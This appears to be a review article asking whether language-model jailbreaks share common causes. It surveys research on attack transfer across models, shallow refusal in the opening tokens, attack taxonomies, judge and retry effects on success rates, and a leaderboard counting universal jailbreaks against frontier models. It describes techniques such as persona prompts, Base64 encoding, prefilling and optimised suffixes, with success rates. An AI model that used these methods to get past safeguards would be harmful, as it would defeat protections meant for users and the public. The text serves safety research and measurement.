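# Do Jailbreaks and Other Safety Failures in Language Models Share a Few Underlying Causes?

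## What it would mean for safety failures to share a cause

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting model can explain how to pick a lock as fluently as how to bake bread, so developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. This refusal training uses example conversations in which the assistant refuses, pairs of answers with the worse one marked, or often both.

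Many products also have filters, which are classifiers separate from the model. An input filter reads the user's prompt and an output filter reads the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that uses both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt, since an answer in coded language can look harmless without the prompt. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output, including refusal training and filters.

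A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give harmful help it would refuse if asked plainly. *Jailbroken* (2023) describes it as a modified version of a prompt that the developer has trained the model to refuse. Jailbreaks fall into families by technique. Some ask the model to play a persona, some put the request into an encoding or a rare language, and some append a suffix that a search algorithm has tuned. A refusal fails when the model writes the harmful help, and a filter fails when it lets the prompt or the answer through. If a product has both safeguards, the attacker must defeat both in the same exchange. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's testers also found a broadly effective jailbreak for every system they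 attacked.

Attackers may succeed against every system because a few mechanisms common to many models cause most of these failures. Those mechanisms might sit in training, where *Jailbroken* pointed to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, or in the way models represent refusal internally. Alternatively, each model may have its own weak spots, left by accidents of its data and training, and attackers may succeed simply by searching each one hard enough.

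### Three meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" causes much of the confusion about this question. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute also uses it for a single attack that works on many requests to a given model. Neither definition requires the attack to work on other models.

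Other researchers call an attack universal if it works across many models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested optimised suffixes on 13 open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Most suffixes tuned on models that had learned refusal only from example answers also worked for new harmful requests from five test collections. Results across models were inconsistent. Suffixes tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco, which had learned refusal only from example answers, did not increase harmful answers on average in three models with preference-based safety training, including Llama2-7B-Chat. An attack can therefore work for many requests but only on a few models. The reverse is also possible, since a rewording might fit only one request but work on a dozen models.

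The third meaning is that different attacks act on the same mechanism inside a model. Personas, encodings and suffixes might all succeed this way, even though they look nothing alike. A shared mechanism would not guarantee that an attack on one model works on others. Suppose every model has a single internal switch for refusal, but training has connected it to different features of the text in each model. All attack families would then work through the switch, but a prompt that turned off refusal in one model could fail to do so in another. An attack that works on several models also doesn't prove that all attacks share a mechanism. Two models with similar training data might share five unrelated weaknesses, and an attack on any of the five would work on both.

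*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small mathematical example of two networks that behave identically but have different internals. The first turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. The second transforms the internal vector by an invertible matrix and adjusts its weights to compensate, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both outputs equally. But adding a vector δ directly to the internals shifts the first output by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), where Q is the matrix that relates the two sets of internals. If Q is a random rotation, the second output is as likely to move in the opposite direction to the first as in the same direction, and the expected size of the shift shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With 4,096 dimensions,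 the strongest attack on the first network has on average only about 1.2% as much effect on the second.

Gupta and colleagues saw much the same in real language models. Attacks that they optimised as internal vectors worked on the target model but mostly failed on others, except where two models' internal geometries were already closely aligned. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) had found that guiding attacks along an internal "acceptance direction" did not help them transfer, and suggested that models may represent harmfulness in different ways. An internal edit that fails to transfer therefore does not rule out a shared cause, because the two models may use the same mechanism in different coordinates.

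### What each hypothesis predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about four things researchers can measure. Transfer here means that an attack found or tuned on one model works on another.

| Measurement | If failures share a cause | If failures are idiosyncratic |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Attacks often work on other developers' models | Success mostly stops at the model on which the attacker tuned the attack |
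| Overlap | Models fail on the same prompts more often than the prompts' difficulty explains | Beyond difficulty, each model fails on prompts of its own |
| Repair | Training against one attack family protects against others | Each family needs its own repair |
| Detection | A detector trained on some families catches unseen ones | The detector misses new families |

None of these measurements is enough on its own to establish whether failures share a cause. An attack may transfer between two models because their developers used some of the same training data. A model trained against persona attacks may resist encoded ones only because it now refuses more requests of every kind, so a test of repair must also count refusals of harmless requests. A detector may catch an unfamiliar attack because the dangerous topic is still recognizable in the text, regardless of what happens inside the model.

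Between the two extremes, for example, models from one developer might share a weakness that other developers' models lack. At the idiosyncratic extreme, a weakness might belong to a single training run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility by comparing models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed is the number that fixes a model's starting values and the order of its training data.

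### Reading and editing a model's internals

Claims about a common mechanism need evidence from inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Researchers look for directions related to behaviour, such as a refusal direction, which controls whether the model refuses, or a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful.

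For an activation x and a direction r of length one, the dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving x + αr, where a negative α subtracts it. Ablation removes the component along r, giving x − (r·x)r, and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged. If ablating a direction makes a model stop refusing, that is evidence that the direction plays a causal part in refusal.

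A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations without changing them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues use such probes as filters that need little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations while answering. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but steering or ablation is needed to test whether the model acts on it.

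Researchers often grade probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A probe with a high AUROC can still fail against attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on activations from Vicuna-7B, a small open model. With a threshold that blocked 1% of ordinary instructions, it stopped 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 100 prompts from an optimised attack. The attack had moved those prompts' scores into the range of harmless prompts.

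### The arithmetic of joint failure

Overlap has an exact measure. Let p1 be the share of prompts on which one system fails and p2 the share on which another fails. Let ρ be the failure correlation between the two yes/no records, which statisticians also call phi. The share of prompts on which both systems fail is then

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

If two systems with failure rates p1 and p2 fail independently, they both fail at a rate of p1·p2. The other term is the covariance of their failures, the amount by which the actual joint failure rate exceeds p1·p2.

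If each system fails on 20% of prompts, the square root is 0.16. The two then fail together on 4% of prompts at ρ = 0 and on 12% at ρ = 0.5. If the systems are two filters in a row, the second removes four fifths of what the first lets through at ρ = 0, but only two fifths at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 it removes nothing, and joint failure stays at 20%. Correlated safeguards can still be worth stacking, but they give much less protection than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

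Alotaibi and Ahmed point out some limits of the formula. Correlations are hard to compare across pairs with different failure rates. If one system fails on half of all prompts and another on a tenth, ρ cannot rise above one third, even when every failure of the stronger system is also a failure of the weaker. The formula also assumes that both systems receive the same input. An attacker who writes a separate prompt for each safeguard may get the same harmful request past both, even if each safeguard would have caught the prompt written for the other. Neither kind of overlap gives the success rate of an attack on the assembled product, where one layer may alter what the next one receives.

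The most serious difficulty is that failures can be correlated without sharing a mechanism. Suppose two systems each fail on 40% of the same half of the prompts, independently of each other within that half, and never fail on the other half. Each system then fails on 20% of all prompts, but both fail on 8%, so ρ is 0.25. If they instead each fail on 80% of the same quarter of the prompts, again independently within that quarter, and never on the rest, ρ rises to 0.75.

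This effect appears in real data. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a model behind each of seven safeguards and compared which of 100 harmful requests got through. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.585, excluding one guard model that blocked nearly everything. It fell to 0.171 after they controlled for how readily the undefended model had complied with each request.

Chang and colleagues corrected for difficulty more finely. One of their prompt collections combines 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both, leaving only the effects specific to each pairing of template and request. Such corrections are necessary, but they can remove too much. A template may be strong against every model because it exploits a weakness they all share, and subtracting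 its strength would then remove evidence for a common cause.

### How judges and repeated tries change a success rate

All of these comparisons start from an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful help. This rate can depend heavily on who or what judges the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked that the answer contained no stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English.

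A less crude judge can also give misleading results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which two systems each have a true failure rate of 50% and a judge correctly labels 80% of each system's answers. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems' answers. Judge errors can also create false overlap if the judge makes the same mistake on similar answers from two models. Chang and colleagues checked for this by labelling 1,200 answers by hand, and the gap between related and less closely related models remained.

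The number of tries matters as much. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed later. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1−p)^K. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 tries per request and the second had one. Repetition can also work without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. The model had refused all 50 when asked once, but over 100 tries the stricter judge counted at least one harmful answer for half of them.

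Trying variants of an attack raises the count in a similar way. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested three versions of one attack on Mistral-7B. The best version succeeded on 69% of prompts. For 88% of prompts, at least one of the three succeeded, since different versions worked on different prompts.

In a study of transfer, how to combine repeated answers depends on what the researcher wants to know. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, take ten answers to each prompt. They use the average score to measure how strong a jailbreak is on its original model, and the highest score to decide whether it succeeds on another model. In a study of overlap, if researchers count any success in hundreds of tries, both models may fail on every prompt, and the correlation between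 two records with no variation is undefined. With a single try, chance makes even identical models disagree. Chang and colleagues therefore collected 20 answers per prompt and compared rates instead of single outcomes. They corrected for the remaining noise by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities, where reliability is the agreement of a model's record with itself. For example, an observed correlation of 0.72 between two models with reliabilities of 0.9 becomes 0.8.

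## Proposed causes in training and the classification of attacks

Companies train their language models in much the same way, with far fewer examples of refusal than of ordinary text. If that training leaves gaps, separately built models should share them. In 2023, *Jailbroken*, by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, proposed two such gaps, and several later classifications of attacks build on them.

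### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These objectives compete when an attacker writes a prompt that makes refusing look like a failure at the first two. In one family of attacks, the attacker tells the model to open its answer enthusiastically. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions. Text that starts with eager agreement rarely turns into a refusal, so the model is then more likely to give harmful help than to refuse. In another family, the attacker forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

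Mismatched generalisation means that refusal training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can handle. A model may learn from the web to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, even if none of its refusal examples used Base64. It may then treat an encoded harmful request as an ordinary instruction.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 attacks, most of them designed around the two causes, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all released that spring. The main test used 32 harmful requests adapted from the companies' own red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The requests succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude when sent without an attack. The best combination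 of techniques succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude. For every request, at least one attack worked on each of the three models.

High success rates don't establish the causes, because an attack can work for a reason other than the one that inspired it. Changing one part of an attack gives better evidence. On GPT-4, asking for an enthusiastic opening worked for 22% of requests, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Rules against refusal wording worked for 25%, and the same rules reversed worked for none. So the content of the instructions mattered, not just the presence of an odd instruction. The samples are small (22% is seven of 32 requests), and the enthusiastic opening never worked on Claude. The researchers had no access to the models' training data or internals, and described their confirmation as indirect.

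The two stronger models, GPT-4 and Claude, differed noticeably in which attacks worked on them. Four attacks that succeeded on at least half of the requests to GPT-4 never succeeded on Claude. One of these was the most effective persona attack, which succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and Claude refused even a harmless request written with the same persona prompt. Yet encoded requests worked about as often on Claude (38%) as on GPT-4 (34%). The role-play training may have fixed one of several separate weaknesses, or it may have taught Claude to recognise persona wording while leaving the conflict between objectives in place.

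Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem. They attributed competing objectives to what training rewards. OpenAI's published method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions and rewards it for predicting ordinary text, so training has to trade safety against both. Mismatched generalisation could even get worse with size, since a larger model learns more formats that refusal training would have to cover.

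The strongest attacks in *Jailbroken* exploited both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, which makes the two causes hard to separate. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tries to test mismatched generalisation with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually. The reasoning is that a combination is less similar to anything in refusal training than each technique is alone. But combining techniques may also add pressure from a competing objective, so a successful attack would not by itself show that mismatched generalisation was the cause.

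### Refusals that depend on the opening words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave a more specific account, proposing that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. To measure this, they compared the chat versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base versions, which had no safety training. They collected 330 harmful requests and a harmful answer to each. They gave both versions of a model the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then compared the two versions' predictions for token k.

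Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the chat model gives each possible next token v the probability P(v), and the base model gives it Q(v), the divergence is

Σ P(v) · log(P(v)/Q(v))

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they separate. In both pairs of models it was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

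The chat models' refusals were also uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests. Such an opening makes a harmful answer much less likely even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers supplied the start of a refusal for it to continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For base Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request seldom fulfil it.

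Training can therefore take a shortcut. Write h₁ for the first token of a harmful answer h to a request x. The probability of the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second can stay as high as before, so anyone who gets the model past the first token can still get the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues explain why the usual training methods don't lower the second factor. The example answers people write for training don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalized for its own answers, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely writes the harmful openings that would be penalized.

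This would explain why separately built models have similar weaknesses without sharing any refusal data. Every base model trained on human writing has learned how refusals continue, and every developer who uses the standard methods leaves the shortcut available. The same pattern appeared in Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, though two small models from one period are limited evidence for a claim about all models.

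The account also connects attacks that look unrelated, because each affects how the answer begins. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the answer and the model continues it. Attackers usually optimise a suffix to make an agreeable opening more likely. Repeated sampling with different randomness settings sometimes produces an opening that isn't a refusal. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, prefilling succeeded on 42.1% of requests with five tokens of a harmful answer and on 57.0% with 40.

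Qi and colleagues then tried to repair the model by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier answers to them. The attack success rate after 40 prefilled tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On the same collection of requests, the success rate of the sampling attack fell from 54.9% to 11.3%, and that of the optimised suffix from 36.5% to 18.4%. The repair weakened all three kinds of attack, as would be expected if they shared a cause. The suffix attack still succeeded about half as often as before, so either the repair was incomplete or suffixes also work in some other way. The researchers had picked all three attacks because they act on the opening of an answer, and the results don't extend to personas or encodings. General usefulness, measured by how often a judge preferred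 the model's answers to those of an older model, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, but this measure would not detect extra refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

A second experiment tested whether protecting the opening of an answer would preserve the model's safety during retraining. Retraining Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values, the rate reached only 4.6%. This supports the view that much of the model's safety depended on those few tokens, although the experiment involved retraining rather than a jailbreak.

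Later work suggests that the shallowness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training on pairs of better and worse answers with a staged version of the same training. It measures how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better. Standard training still had some effect that far into an answer, so "a few tokens deep" describes where the effect is concentrated rather than a sharp boundary.

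A model can continue a harmful answer even when its activations contain information about the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that reinserts, partway through an answer, the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A linear probe on the activations at those markers could separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as the answer grew longer. Activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. On this evidence, shallow alignment is a failure to use this information after the opening of the answer.

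### How researchers sort attacks

If a few weaknesses in training cause most failures, we might expect the many known attacks to fall into a few groups. Several teams have produced such groupings, using different rules and for different purposes.

MLCommons (2026), a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, wanted categories that different organisations could apply in the same way. It gives each attack exactly one category, because overlapping categories reduce agreement between annotators and make comparisons between organisations unstable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the resulting scheme, which has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. It classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism.

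*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into seven families and allows several labels per conversation. It links its encoding family to mismatched generalisation and its goal-conflict family to competing objectives. The other five are impersonation, persuasion, claims of special privileges, overloading the model with complexity, and data poisoning, which here means planting misleading material earlier in the conversation.

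Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) sorted published attacks directly by cause in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They kept Wei's two causes and added a third, a lack of robustness, meaning that a small change to the input can produce a very different output. A fourth group holds attacks that combine causes.

| Scheme | Groups | Treatment of an attack that fits several groups |
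|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues (MLCommons) | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 mechanisms | One label, by dominant mechanism |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 7 families | Several labels |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | 3 causes | A separate "mixed" group |

A fourth scheme, from *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also has seven types, though not the same seven. One type covers attacks written by another language model, and a second covers attacks spread over several turns of conversation. A persuasive prompt could therefore fall under different types depending on whether a person or a language model wrote it, even though the target model would receive the same words. Zhou, Sun and Meng similarly criticize existing taxonomies for concentrating on how attackers manipulate prompts and neglecting the underlying mechanisms.

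### Why few categories do not imply few causes

The number of groups depends partly on how finely researchers sort the attacks. The MLCommons scheme sorts the same attacks into four, eight or 17 groups at three levels of detail, and no property of the models determines which level is the right one to count. The level also affects the measured success rates. In the data from Giarrusso and colleagues, goal-conflict attacks as a family succeeded 11.9% of the time, but one technique in that family, dictating how an answer begins, succeeded in 31.1% of conversations that combined it with other techniques.

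Those figures come from a red-teaming challenge in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Success rates by attack family ranged from 9.4% for encoding to 17.2% for data poisoning, compared with 6.4% for conversations that used no technique. The data don't indicate whether the seven families exploit one weakness or several.

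Most conversations had more than one label, so one success can count for several families. The successes listed for the seven families add up to 311, although only 185 conversations succeeded. This overlap tends to pull the families' rates together. The gap between the highest and lowest rates (34 of 198 conversations against 13 of 139) is about twice what chance would typically produce. That is weak evidence of a real difference, because this pair is the most extreme of 21 possible pairs. The students' nine tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. One of them, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, had a success rate of 48% and skewed the comparison of techniques. Some tasks, such as extracting a hidden word, did not involve harmful help.

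Even with clean success rates, two attacks may succeed equally often for different reasons, as Xu and colleagues point out. Sorting attacks by cause would avoid this problem if researchers could identify the cause of each success. Peláez-González and colleagues infer the cause from how an attack is built, but they list ten methods for attacking text models that combine causes, including two that involve all three. Their third cause, lack of robustness, is also hard to distinguish from their second, mismatched generalisation. They attribute lack of robustness to poor generalisation in regions of harmful text with too few training examples, which is close to the definition of mismatched generalisation.

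The cause assigned to an attack can depend on the theory used, as attacks that force an agreeable opening show. When the attacker asks for the opening in the prompt, *Jailbroken* attributes the attack's success to competing objectives. When the attacker writes the opening directly into the answer, Peláez-González and colleagues attribute it to mismatched generalisation. Qi and colleagues would explain both by shallow alignment. These explanations may all be partly right. Refusal training may not have covered answers with agreeable openings (mismatched generalisation), leaving nothing to counter the model's tendency to continue text plausibly (competing objectives). The model's safety would then depend on its first few tokens (shallow alignment).

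A single technique can thus work through several causes, and encoded requests are another example. Wei and colleagues class them under mismatched generalisation, but they found that the form of the answer mattered as well as the form of the request, and took this as a sign that the opening words of an answer guide refusal. Several techniques can also work through one cause, as prefilling, suffixes and repeated sampling appear to do. Attack categories describe what the attacker does, so counting them cannot establish how many causes there are in the model. Interventions are more informative. The repair that weakened three attacks at once is stronger evidence of a common cause than any scheme that groups them together, and Claude's resistance to personas but not encodings is a reason to doubt that those two share a cause.

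Classifications still matter for measurement because, as MLCommons notes, the taxonomy determines which attacks a benchmark covers and in what proportions. If a benchmark has ten persona attacks and one encoding attack, two models that are both weak against persona attacks could get similar scores even if they respond differently to encoding attacks.

### When an attack fails because the model cannot read it

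Maple and colleagues tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then under attack. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to an average of 18.65% across 11 attacks. Role-play and templates produced the most, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, special characters, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small alterations to the text all produced between 12.0% and 14.9%. Encoding was also the weakest family in the Italian challenge. One possible explanation is that models have learned to refuse encoded requests.

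An encoded request can also fail because the model can't decode it. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold below which the model misreads the prompt and gives a harmless answer. Above that threshold, the attack succeeds unless safety training covers the encoded form. They suggest that the low success rates they found for encoding attacks may reflect this threshold rather than refusal.

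*Jailbroken* offers an early example, because it reports unclear answers separately from refusals. The main Base64 attack succeeded on only 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 34% on GPT-4, because the weaker model could not read the prompt, not because it was safer. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused just 6% of the requests and gave unclear answers to the other 91%, while GPT-4 refused 66% and gave no unclear answers.

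The problem can also distort comparisons between attacks on a single model. A simple letter-substitution cipher succeeded on 16% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 34% for Base64. But 62% of the answers to the cipher were unclear, and five of the 12 clear ones (42%) were harmful. Twelve answers are too few to rank the two attacks, but the gap between 16% and 34% may come entirely from how well GPT-4 reads each encoding. Translation into rarely used languages raises the same problem, since a model may answer poorly because it knows the language poorly.

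An automated judge also has to decode encoded answers, and if it can't, it may pass unsafe ones as safe. In a check against human labels, the judge that Maple and colleagues used missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If the second rate had applied throughout the main test, about 38% of answers would have been flagged even for a model that never gave an unsafe one, which is above the average reported for every attack category. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the main test than in the check. It is unknown how those errors were spread across attack categories, so the ranking of the categories is uncertain.

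Three of the larger models in the benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers to attack prompts than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to interpret the altered prompts, the judge may have failed to read the models' answers, or the models may have recognised the prompts as jailbreaks and refused them. Their data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

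This confound can make causes look less widely shared than they are, or more so. Suppose an encoding attack works on large models from three developers but fails on their small models. The attack would seem to exploit a quirk of certain models, but the small ones might have the same gap in their refusal training and simply be unable to decode the request. The vulnerability would then appear in more capable successors. Conversely, two small models that cannot decode a set of prompts will both show no safety failures on them. If a test mixes those prompts with others, this agreement raises the failure correlation even if the models' safeguards have nothing in common.

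A partial remedy is to send harmless requests in the same encoding and check whether the model can carry them out. Wei and colleagues included one harmless request in their tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to answer it under the more complex attacks, which supported their view that the model could not follow those attacks. However, a model can also fail this check by refusing everything that resembles a jailbreak, as Claude v1.3 did with personas. An unclear answer to a harmless encoded request points to a lack of ability, while a refusal suggests that the model is reacting to the prompt's form rather than its content.

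## How often one attack works on many models

Attackers can rarely inspect a commercial model's internals, but they can develop attacks on open models and try them on commercial ones. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that such attacks often work, though other researchers soon disputed how often.

### The dispute over optimised suffixes

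Zou and colleagues used a search algorithm to build suffixes of mostly meaningless tokens that make a model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. To help the suffixes work on other models, they tuned each one on 25 requests and several open models at once. They tuned two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco. They then tested the suffixes with 388 other requests on commercial models not used in the tuning. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

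| Model | Plain request | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The fourth suffix in the last column is the other three joined together. For Google's PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight answers to each prompt, so the 66.0% allows up to 32 tries per request.

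Transfer depended on which open models the researchers used to tune the suffix. Adding Guanaco to the set greatly raised success on Claude 1 but slightly lowered it on GPT-4. Tuning for too long reduced transfer, apparently because the suffix began to fit quirks of the open models. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain the high success rates on OpenAI's models. If so, the shared weakness would come from training on another model's answers rather than from anything common to all language models.

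Meade and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 with a stricter design. They made three suffixes from each of three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models used in the earlier work. They averaged the results instead of keeping the best, subtracted the success rate of requests without a suffix, and had a classifier judge whether each answer was harmful. Measured this way, the suffixes' average gain on Llama2-7B-Chat and two other preference-trained models was zero.

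They also tuned suffixes directly on six preference-trained models, singly and in pairs, for nine combinations in all. The suffixes worked on the 7B or 13B Llama 2 chat model only if the tuning had included that model. Suffixes tuned on the 7B version failed on the 13B version and vice versa, although Meta had built both.

We can learn little about transfer from some of these failures, because the suffixes were weak even on the model they were tuned on. Suffixes tuned on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. The suffixes tuned on Vicuna are better evidence of a real difference between models, since Vicuna is easy to attack this way and the preference-trained models still resisted them.

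The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so the companies may have blocked such suffixes before the later study. The studies also measured success differently. One counted an attack as successful if any of four suffixes worked, which can give a high success rate even when the average suffix rarely works, while the other averaged across suffixes. Meade and colleagues accepted that widely transferable suffixes might exist, but concluded that this search method doesn't find them reliably.

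Preference training cannot fully explain which models resisted. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences, yet 86.6% of requests succeeded with at least one suffix. Other aspects of training, or filters that outsiders can't see, must account for part of the difference.

### Images tuned against one model rarely work on another

Vision-language models take pictures as well as text, and an attacker can tune the pixels of a picture much as Zou and colleagues tuned a suffix. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* reports a test of such images on more than 40 open models, including 18 that the researchers built for the purpose. The images worked on the model or models used for tuning but had almost no effect on any others.

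The attacks failed to transfer even between models that shared an image-processing component or a language model. Two systems built on the same language model presumably refuse requests in much the same way, so the attacks probably failed to transfer despite a shared refusal mechanism.

Transfer partly succeeded only between models with identical starting points and slightly different image training data, and between snapshots of a single model at different stages of training. Tuning the attack on a larger group of models very similar to the target also helped considerably, which suggests that transfer of this kind depends on how alike the models' internals are. Work published in 2026, including *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues), obtained more transfer between models.

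### FAR.AI's test of four frontier models

An attacker can also skip the tuning and reuse public techniques. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested how well leading commercial models resist them. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks from published research, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. Twenty-three are ways of presenting the harmful request. The rest modify or extend an attack, for example with a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message.

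The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice. Neither set was specific to any one model. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. For each model and domain, the team took the combinations that did well on small samples and tested them on a full set of 72 requests. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

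| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The team also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous versions from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

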